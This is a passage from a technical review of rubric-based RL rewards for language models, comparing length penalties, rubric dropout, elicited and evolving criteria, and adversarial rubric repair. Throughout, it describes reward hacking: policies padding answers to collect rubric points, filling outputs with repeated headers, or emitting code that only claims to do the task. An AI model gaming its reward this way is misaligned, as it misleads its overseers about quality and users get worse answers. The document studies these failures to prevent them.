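A precision reward treats a useful point that the rubric writer forgot as padding, so omissions in the rubric do more harm. HealthBench offers a check on how much useful content is lost, because physicians wrote its criteria separately. Coverage there was 25.2% with FORK and 25.9% with the coverage reward, so the shorter answers lost little that the physicians wanted. The loss was larger on the science benchmark ResearchQA, where coverage was 58.9% with FORK and 64.4% without it.

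A policy can also pad useful sentences, because a sentence that serves a criterion counts in full however long it is. When Ryu and colleagues treated each line of text as one unit in the simpler version of FORK, average length rose from 4,312 to 5,775 characters and the win rate fell from 44.0% to 37.8%. Coarser units apparently allow more unneeded text. The correctness check is stricter, since one false claim makes the whole unit incorrect, but padding still passes if it is true.

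### Subtracting points for length

A length penalty can be computed without judging an answer's content. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) uses a typical version for open-ended tasks. The penalty is zero up to a minimum length, falls as the answer gets longer, and stays at −1 beyond a maximum length. A coefficient sets the penalty's weight relative to the other parts of the reward. Because the penalty is capped, an answer already past the maximum can get longer without further penalty.

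Training sometimes seems to need a length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answer length stayed stable when the rubric-based reward included a length penalty and grew without limit when the researchers removed it. With plain GRPO, answers shrank almost to nothing, so adding a length penalty to that reward would have made the problem worse.

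The right size for a length penalty depends on how much reward extra text earns. In the strong-judge medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues, the rubric score rose by 13.5 points while answers grew by about 3,700 characters, or roughly 3.7 points per 1,000 characters. With a penalty below that rate, the average addition would still have raised the total reward. A larger penalty would also have discouraged useful content that earns few points for its length. For example, a uniform penalty could remove several sentences of advice on treating a fever at different ages but keep a one-sentence disclaimer.

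### When a length charge reverses the update

Even a moderate charge can change which answers GRPO reinforces. In this invented group, the charge is 0.05 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000.

| Rubric score | Length | Update without charge | Score after charge | Update with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2,000 | less likely | 0.60 | more likely |
| 0.62 | 3,000 | less likely | 0.57 | less likely |
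| 0.66 | 5,000 | more likely | 0.51 | less likely |
| 0.72 | 4,000 | more likely | 0.62 | more likely |

The length penalty lowers the group mean from 0.65 to 0.575. The answer with the lowest rubric score is now above the mean, even though its own score did not change.

In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a length penalty changes the sign of an answer's advantage. They applied GR³, which scales rewards down for longer answers, to stored groups of answers. The sign changed for 18.56% of advantages when they used scores from a rubric judge, but for only 0.15% when they reduced the same scores to pass or fail. Rubric scores within a group often lie close together, so a small adjustment can push an answer across the group's mean.

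They then trained Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash on 13,000 open-ended prompts with a learned reward model. GR³ and a second method that puts length into the reward produced outputs about 32% shorter than those from training without a length penalty, but kept only 68% to 75% of the quality gain from that training. The largest loss was on difficult dialogue prompts, where GLM's score fell from 60.2 to about 50. Cancelling every update whose sign had reversed raised the share of the gain GR³ kept on Qwen from 75.5% to 86.8%, so the reversals explain a little under half of GR³'s loss on that model.

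Their alternative, QGLAS, calculates advantages from the quality score alone. It then adds a bonus to answers that score above the group mean and are shorter than the average above-mean answer. In the table, only the 4,000-character answer would get the bonus. The bonus is larger when the good answers have similar scores, and it never changes the sign of an advantage. The two models kept 102.0% and 98.4% of the quality gain with outputs about 32% shorter.

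QGLAS assumes that the score measures quality. If the 5,000-character answer got its 0.66 by padding, a length penalty should reverse its update, but QGLAS would keep reinforcing it. Weng and colleagues tested QGLAS with a rubric reward, and outputs became 28% shorter while the average score hardly changed, from 27.02 to 26.98. But training on that rubric without QGLAS had lengthened outputs by only 9%, and these lengths include the model's reasoning as well as its answer, so the test doesn't show that QGLAS could control the threefold growth seen in medicine.

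### How much of the benefit is just brevity

A length penalty lowers the reward for true and false sentences alike, so a precision reward should do better at the same length. Ryu and colleagues didn't test this directly by training a policy with a plain length penalty. FORK's success could also have a simpler explanation, which is that shorter answers win more often. Among the nine medical policies in their main comparison, the three with answers under 4,400 characters each won at least 44% of comparisons with the base model, while the six with answers over 6,600 characters each won at most 21%.

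A comparison across studies suggests that win rates depend on more than length. The FORK variant that treated lines as units wrote 5,775 characters on average, and the coverage-trained, strong-judge policy of Mahmoud and colleagues wrote 5,778. Both started from the same model, and GPT-5.4 judged both with the same prompt. The FORK variant won 37.8% of comparisons, while the other policy won at most 27%. The training judges and test questions differed, so the gap is only suggestive. In the clinical study, halving the response limit did little to improve appropriateness, which also suggests that cutting text without regard to content achieves less than cutting it selectively.

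### Adjusting a test score for length

Developers also correct for length when they report results, which changes the published score but not the model. OpenAI adopted such a correction for HealthBench and for HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations written by physicians about clinical work. OpenAI notes that longer answers may contain valuable information but can also raise scores without being more useful.

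adjusted score = raw score − k × (average length − 2,000) / 500

Length is measured in characters, and k is the number of points gained per 500 extra characters in OpenAI's verbosity comparison, which is 2.99 for HealthBench and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.1 averaged 4,222 characters on HealthBench, 2,222 more than 2,000, so its score drops from 64.2 to 64.2 − 2.99 × 2,222/500 = 50.9.

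Later scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which applies the same correction.

| Model | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 64.7 |
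| Claude Opus 5 | 67.1 | 57.8 | 73.4 | 59.8 |

The correction changes the rankings. Among the OpenAI models in the table, GPT-5.1 has the highest raw HealthBench score and the lowest adjusted one. Astra gains points on HealthBench because its answers are short, averaging 1,760 characters. Claude Opus 5 leads on both tests before the correction but trails Astra on both after it. Its drop on HealthBench Professional implies answers of about 6,600 characters, twice as long as Astra's. However, the two companies used different graders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, which used GPT-5.4 as the grader, gives Opus 5 an adjusted score of 56.4 on that test, while Anthropic gives it 59.8.

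Other length corrections have had smaller effects. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a statistical correction for length and formatting lowered the win rates of policies trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points but did not change their ranking.

The HealthBench correction removes the average value of extra text, including any part that was useful. A model benefits from writing more only if it uses the extra text better than OpenAI's models typically did. The correction is reasonable for comparing finished models, and OpenAI doesn't mention the penalty in the models' prompts.

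If the same formula were used as a training reward under GRPO, the 2,000-character baseline would cancel out and only the penalty per character would matter. On HealthBench, a 2,000-character answer would have to earn 12 points more than an empty one to offset its length penalty. GPT-5.5 easily earns that many, but the base model of Ryu and colleagues covered only 13.4% of the HealthBench rubrics, so a penalty this large could teach a small policy to write almost nothing.

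## Changing or repairing the rubric so that it is harder to exploit

Precision rewards and length penalties leave the rubric fixed. Some researchers change it during training, by hiding part of it at each step or by writing new criteria as the policy changes. Others look for its weaknesses before training starts.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* adapts dropout from neural networks, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. At each training step, the method removes a random share of a prompt's criteria, usually 30% to 50%, but always keeps at least three, and computes the reward from those that remain. The training judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

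All answers to a prompt must be graded on the same subset of criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another. Suppose the rubric for the iron tablets has six equally weighted criteria: taking the tablets on an empty stomach, orange juice, constipation, dark stools, keeping the tablets away from children, and a blood test. One answer covers the first four and another only the first two.

| Criteria scored | Four-point answer | Two-point answer |
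|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Separate subsets: last three for the four-point answer, first three for the other | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Shared subset: orange juice, constipation, blood test | 0.67 | 0.33 |

If the two answers are graded on separate subsets of the criteria, GRPO could reinforce the two-point answer, even though the four-point answer contains everything in it. If they are graded on the same subset, the four-point answer always scores at least as high.

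Rubrics often contain several criteria that reward the same content, which weakens the method. One medical rubric, on the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow (an elbow injury), has three criteria about it becoming rare after age five. If the method drops each criterion with 50% probability, it drops all three in only 0.5³ = 12.5% of steps, and in the other steps at least one still rewards that content. Block Dropout therefore groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group as a unit, so the whole requirement is removed about half the time.

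### What dropout changed

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, also scored the policy's answers to questions from the hard subset of HealthBench or from ResearchQA. In the medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the eight-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%.

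The table compares that policy with one trained at 50% dropout. The last two rows are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from the stronger judge | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Late score from the stronger judge | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Criteria that only the training judge accepts | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |

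Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the late score with dropout is still 12 points below that run's best. Stopping the run without dropout at its best checkpoint would have given a much better policy than either run had late in training. But stopping at the right time requires a stronger judge or another warning signal, such as the self-internalization gap, so dropout is most useful when nobody is monitoring training closely. Dropout also leaves most of the judge's errors in place.

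The medical gain may be partly chance. The researchers ran one dropout setting twice with the four-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, and the late scores were 26.2 and 23.1. That difference is larger than the 1.9-point gain in the table, and the lower score is no better than the 23.2 of the run without dropout. The science results are better evidence of a real effect, because the gains are larger and the late score rose at all three model sizes and both dropout rates.

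The same repeated runs weaken the case for Block Dropout. It beat independent dropout in all six combinations of domain and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from comparing the later run of each method in the medical domain with the four-billion-parameter policy. The earlier run of independent dropout scored higher than both Block Dropout runs.

### Why dropout doesn't remove the incentive to write more

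*Rubric Dropout* reports only one result about length: late in training, the answers from the science policy trained without dropout all reached the generation limit. These answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Policies trained with dropout wrote more varied text, but the paper doesn't report how long their answers were, and no judge compared the answers without a rubric. The improved scores come from benchmarks that mostly reward content, so they don't measure whether padding decreased.

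Counting only a random half of the criteria at each step does not seem to remove the incentive to add text. In the iron example, the expected scores of the long and short answers would still be 0.70 and 0.40.

Criterion dropout adds noise to the reward, and the amount depends on where an answer's lead comes from. Suppose one answer beats another by 10 points, and each criterion has a 50% chance of staying in the reward.

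| Source of the 10-point lead | Average lead under dropout | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion worth 10 points | 5 | 5.0 |
| Ten criteria worth 1 point each | 5 | 1.6 |

The researchers offer this as an intuition for why dropout discourages tricks aimed at a single criterion, and they don't claim to have established the mechanism. If the intuition is right, dropout should do little to discourage a policy from adding many claims, because such a policy gains its lead through many small criteria, and dropout barely changes that lead.

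Dropout also can't add a missing criterion, such as one on false statements. Where avoidance criteria exist, dropout removes them as often as the others, so the balance between the two stays the same on average. In the rubric on nursemaid's elbow, fourteen criteria require content and two require a brief, focused answer. One of the fourteen requires a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit".

An alternative is to keep every criterion and change the weights. The researchers tested a simplified version of POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ. Its late medical score was 27.0, below the untreated run. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports better results from reweighting. Its method weights criteria by how difficult they are and how well they separate better answers from worse ones, and it scored 1.7 points above plain GRPO. The median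 answer was also shorter in all 12 combinations of dataset and policy, with average reductions between 10.6% and 47.9% depending on the policy. POW3R also did better than plain GRPO in that study, so its low score in the dropout experiments probably doesn't reflect a problem with reweighting itself.

### Eliciting criteria from pairs of answers

New criteria can address faults that the rubric's original writers missed. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an accurate but unnecessary remark about solubility gets the same 9 points.

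At each step, their method pairs eight of the policy's answers to a prompt with eight answers from a comparison model, which is either the base model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini reads each pair, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. It is instructed to look for reward hacking and to base every criterion on something in the two answers. Another model call merges duplicates, and about eight new criteria are added to the human-written ones before scoring.

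The instructions allow only positive weights, so the method can't add a criterion that subtracts points. It can still add one that rewards an answer for avoiding a fault, such as "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration". Criteria against gaming the rubric made up 7.7% of the samples that the researchers sorted by theme. Most of the other large groups cover qualities such as feasibility, evidence and organisation, and an answer can usually meet those criteria by saying more.

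In a published chemistry example, the human-written rubric for a synthesis starting from glyoxal has 20 criteria, and its six penalties make up 41% of the absolute weight. Elicitation added 13 criteria with a total weight of 43, which reduced the penalties' share to 27%. One of the added criteria, worth 3 points, rewards a concise and focused answer, but others reward including reaction monitoring, purification, economic analysis and advice on scaling up.

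Rezaei and colleagues justify adding criteria with a bound on the error in each training update:

error ≤ C × total weight of the missing criteria

The error is the difference between the update from the written rubric and the update from a complete one, and C depends on the policy. Reducing the number of missing criteria lowers the maximum error. But the bound assumes that every added criterion belongs in the complete rubric and has the right weight, which a model comparing two answers can't guarantee.

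The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 everyday prompts and tested it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with a reference model's. The length-controlled win rate statistically corrects for the effect of length on the judge's choices.

| Training reward | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
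| With fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| With criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| With criteria from pairs, against the base model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| With criteria from pairs, against the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The length-controlled results support a more modest conclusion than the rise from 46.4% to 55.0% that Rezaei and colleagues emphasise. Human-written rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16 points but didn't raise the length-controlled rate. Elicitation added 2 to 4 points to the length-controlled rate, and the fixed requirements achieved most of that gain without any new criteria during training. These requirements come from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* and include the rule against excessive or off-topic material.

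Comparing the policy with the base model gave the highest corrected rate. This makes sense if answers grow slowly, because neighbouring versions of a policy write answers of similar length, while a comparison with the base model would make the growth obvious. The difference of about one point is too small to confirm this explanation.

Elicitation raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers, from 36.2% to 38.1%. The method needs many model calls. Three passes over the 1,500 everyday prompts take about 36,000 pairwise comparisons, plus the calls that merge duplicates.

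### Evolving rubrics in DR Tulu

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses changing rubrics to train an eight-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, a model writes an initial rubric for each prompt, usually from search results, and this rubric stays in use throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's eight answers, including what the policy found in its searches, and proposes up to five new criteria.

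Unlike the elicitation method, this one explicitly calls for negative criteria as well as positive ones. Each negative criterion must describe an active mistake rather than a missing feature, which avoids penalties that really demand more content. The instructions also forbid pairs that state the same requirement both ways, such as a reward for clear explanations and a penalty for unclear ones.

The system then scores the answers and discards any new criterion on which they all score the same. Of the rest, it keeps the five with the largest spread in scores. This suits GRPO but has a drawback for avoidance criteria. If all eight answers are padded, a criterion against padding has no spread, so the system drops it, and the instructions tell the model not to propose such criteria anyway. Once a policy stops making a mistake, the system also drops the criterion against it, and the mistake can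 return unpenalized until the model proposes the criterion again.

Negative criteria worked in a small experiment. The researchers trained a model on one request, for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a language model looks up documents before answering. The only initial criterion was that the answer mention the first paper on the technique. Some answers consisted of Python code that claimed to create the survey. With evolving rubrics, new negative criteria penalised irrelevant code, and such answers became less common than in a run with the fixed criterion.

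In the main experiments, removing the evolving criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued. The experiment removed positive and negative criteria together, so their separate effects are unknown. Output length fell early in training, then rose slowly and fell again after thousands of steps. This is more encouraging than the steady growth in the medical experiments, but without lengths for the fixed-rubric run, we can't tell whether the evolving criteria were responsible.

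Using search to write criteria may matter as much as updating them. Shao and colleagues found that only 22% of criteria written without search stated a specific fact, compared with 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of the evolving ones. When a criterion names the benchmarks an answer must discuss, the judge has less room to accept a loose match than when any mention of benchmarks earns credit.

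The final run took 70 days and about 27,000 GPU hours, mostly because of limits on how fast the system could query search services. The paper doesn't report the cost of writing criteria separately. A cheaper version that used Qwen3-8B both to judge and to write criteria gained 4.4 points in 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 for the version with OpenAI's models.

### Attacking a rubric before training

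Both of these methods find a fault only after the policy has produced it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find weaknesses in advance. Their system, RubricArmor, has a model write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. In one example, the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but says it is in Asia gets full marks.

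Each round of attack and repair has several checks:

1. The attacker writes a flawed answer and describes the flaw.
2. The training judge confirms that the answer meets every criterion.
3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the flaw is real and does substantial harm.
4. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the flaw.
5. The training judge confirms that the flawed answer now fails, and a reviewer checks that the new rubric still accepts other good answers.

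The process stops after seven rounds or after three in a row without an accepted change. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so most repairs must have reworded or replaced criteria.

Yang and colleagues first tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Repaired rubrics ranked 77.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired ones and 74.0% for the best alternative method. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing an actual flawed answer.

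They then trained three small policies on 2,000 user requests. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns are scores on the hard subset of HealthBench, which they did not use in training.

| Rubrics used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Communication | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.7% | 28.9% | 52.7 | 13.6 |
| Written directly by a model | 32.9% | 30.2% | 53.2 | 15.2 |
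| Refined by comparing strong answers | 40.0% | 31.9% | 51.2 | 16.1 |
| Repaired by RubricArmor | 39.6% | 33.6% | 56.3 | 18.4 |

Refining a rubric by comparing strong answers, much as RubricHub does in its last step, gave the same ordinary win rate as RubricArmor but a lower corrected win rate. For all three policies, communication quality fell with this method but rose with RubricArmor. RubricArmor's repaired rubrics therefore seem to have improved completeness without the usual loss of clarity. The evidence is indirect because the paper doesn't report answer lengths. With Qwen3-4B, the corrected win rate was also only 0.7 points higher than with unrepaired rubrics.

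Padding may still get through because the quality judge must find that a flaw substantially harms the task, and four unnecessary paragraphs in a correct answer might not do that much harm.

The extra computation happens before training, and the finished rubric can be reused. Because the training judge checks one criterion per call, a successful round on a rubric with four or five criteria takes roughly a dozen calls. A RubricHub medical rubric with 30 criteria would need more than 60, and the attacker would have to satisfy all 30 at once.

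### Checking a rubric's quality

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine faults to look for when inspecting a rubric without attacking it, including missing criteria, duplicates, bundled requirements and badly chosen weights. The paper calls a rubric "hackable" if an answer could easily earn full marks even though it fails the request or is of poor quality. Its example rubric gives 5 points for at least ten advantages and 5 for at least ten disadvantages, but doesn't check whether any of them are relevant or distinct.

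By this test, the original iron-tablet rubric is hackable too.

To test whether such faults can be measured, the researchers made 720 damaged versions of 60 expert-written rubrics, with known faults. They computed 17 measures for each rubric, such as how many of five simulated experts consider a criterion essential. A simple classifier using these measures identified the fault in 75.0% of cases, compared with 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 reading the rubric directly. But the classifier compared each damaged rubric with its intact original, which someone checking a new rubric doesn't have.

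Their findings on weights apply to undamaged rubrics. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, criteria that the simulated experts considered less essential tended to carry more weight. The researchers also calculated that an answer that fails only the most lightly weighted essential criterion keeps an average of 95% of the total score. An answer can therefore miss something essential while losing little of its score, which is the problem conjunctive grouping is meant to solve.

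Merging several criteria into one raised the rubric's measured relevance, even though it made the rubric worse. An automated system that selects rubrics by average relevance would therefore tend to favour compound criteria, which judges often credit when an answer meets only part of them.

Aich and colleagues trained no policy, so nobody yet knows whether training on rubrics that pass these checks leads to better answers. Their full-marks question, which RubricArmor also uses, may be too narrow, because under GRPO a policy can benefit from padding without reaching a perfect score. The edit test from the clinical study is stricter, since it checks whether added material raises the score of an ordinary answer.
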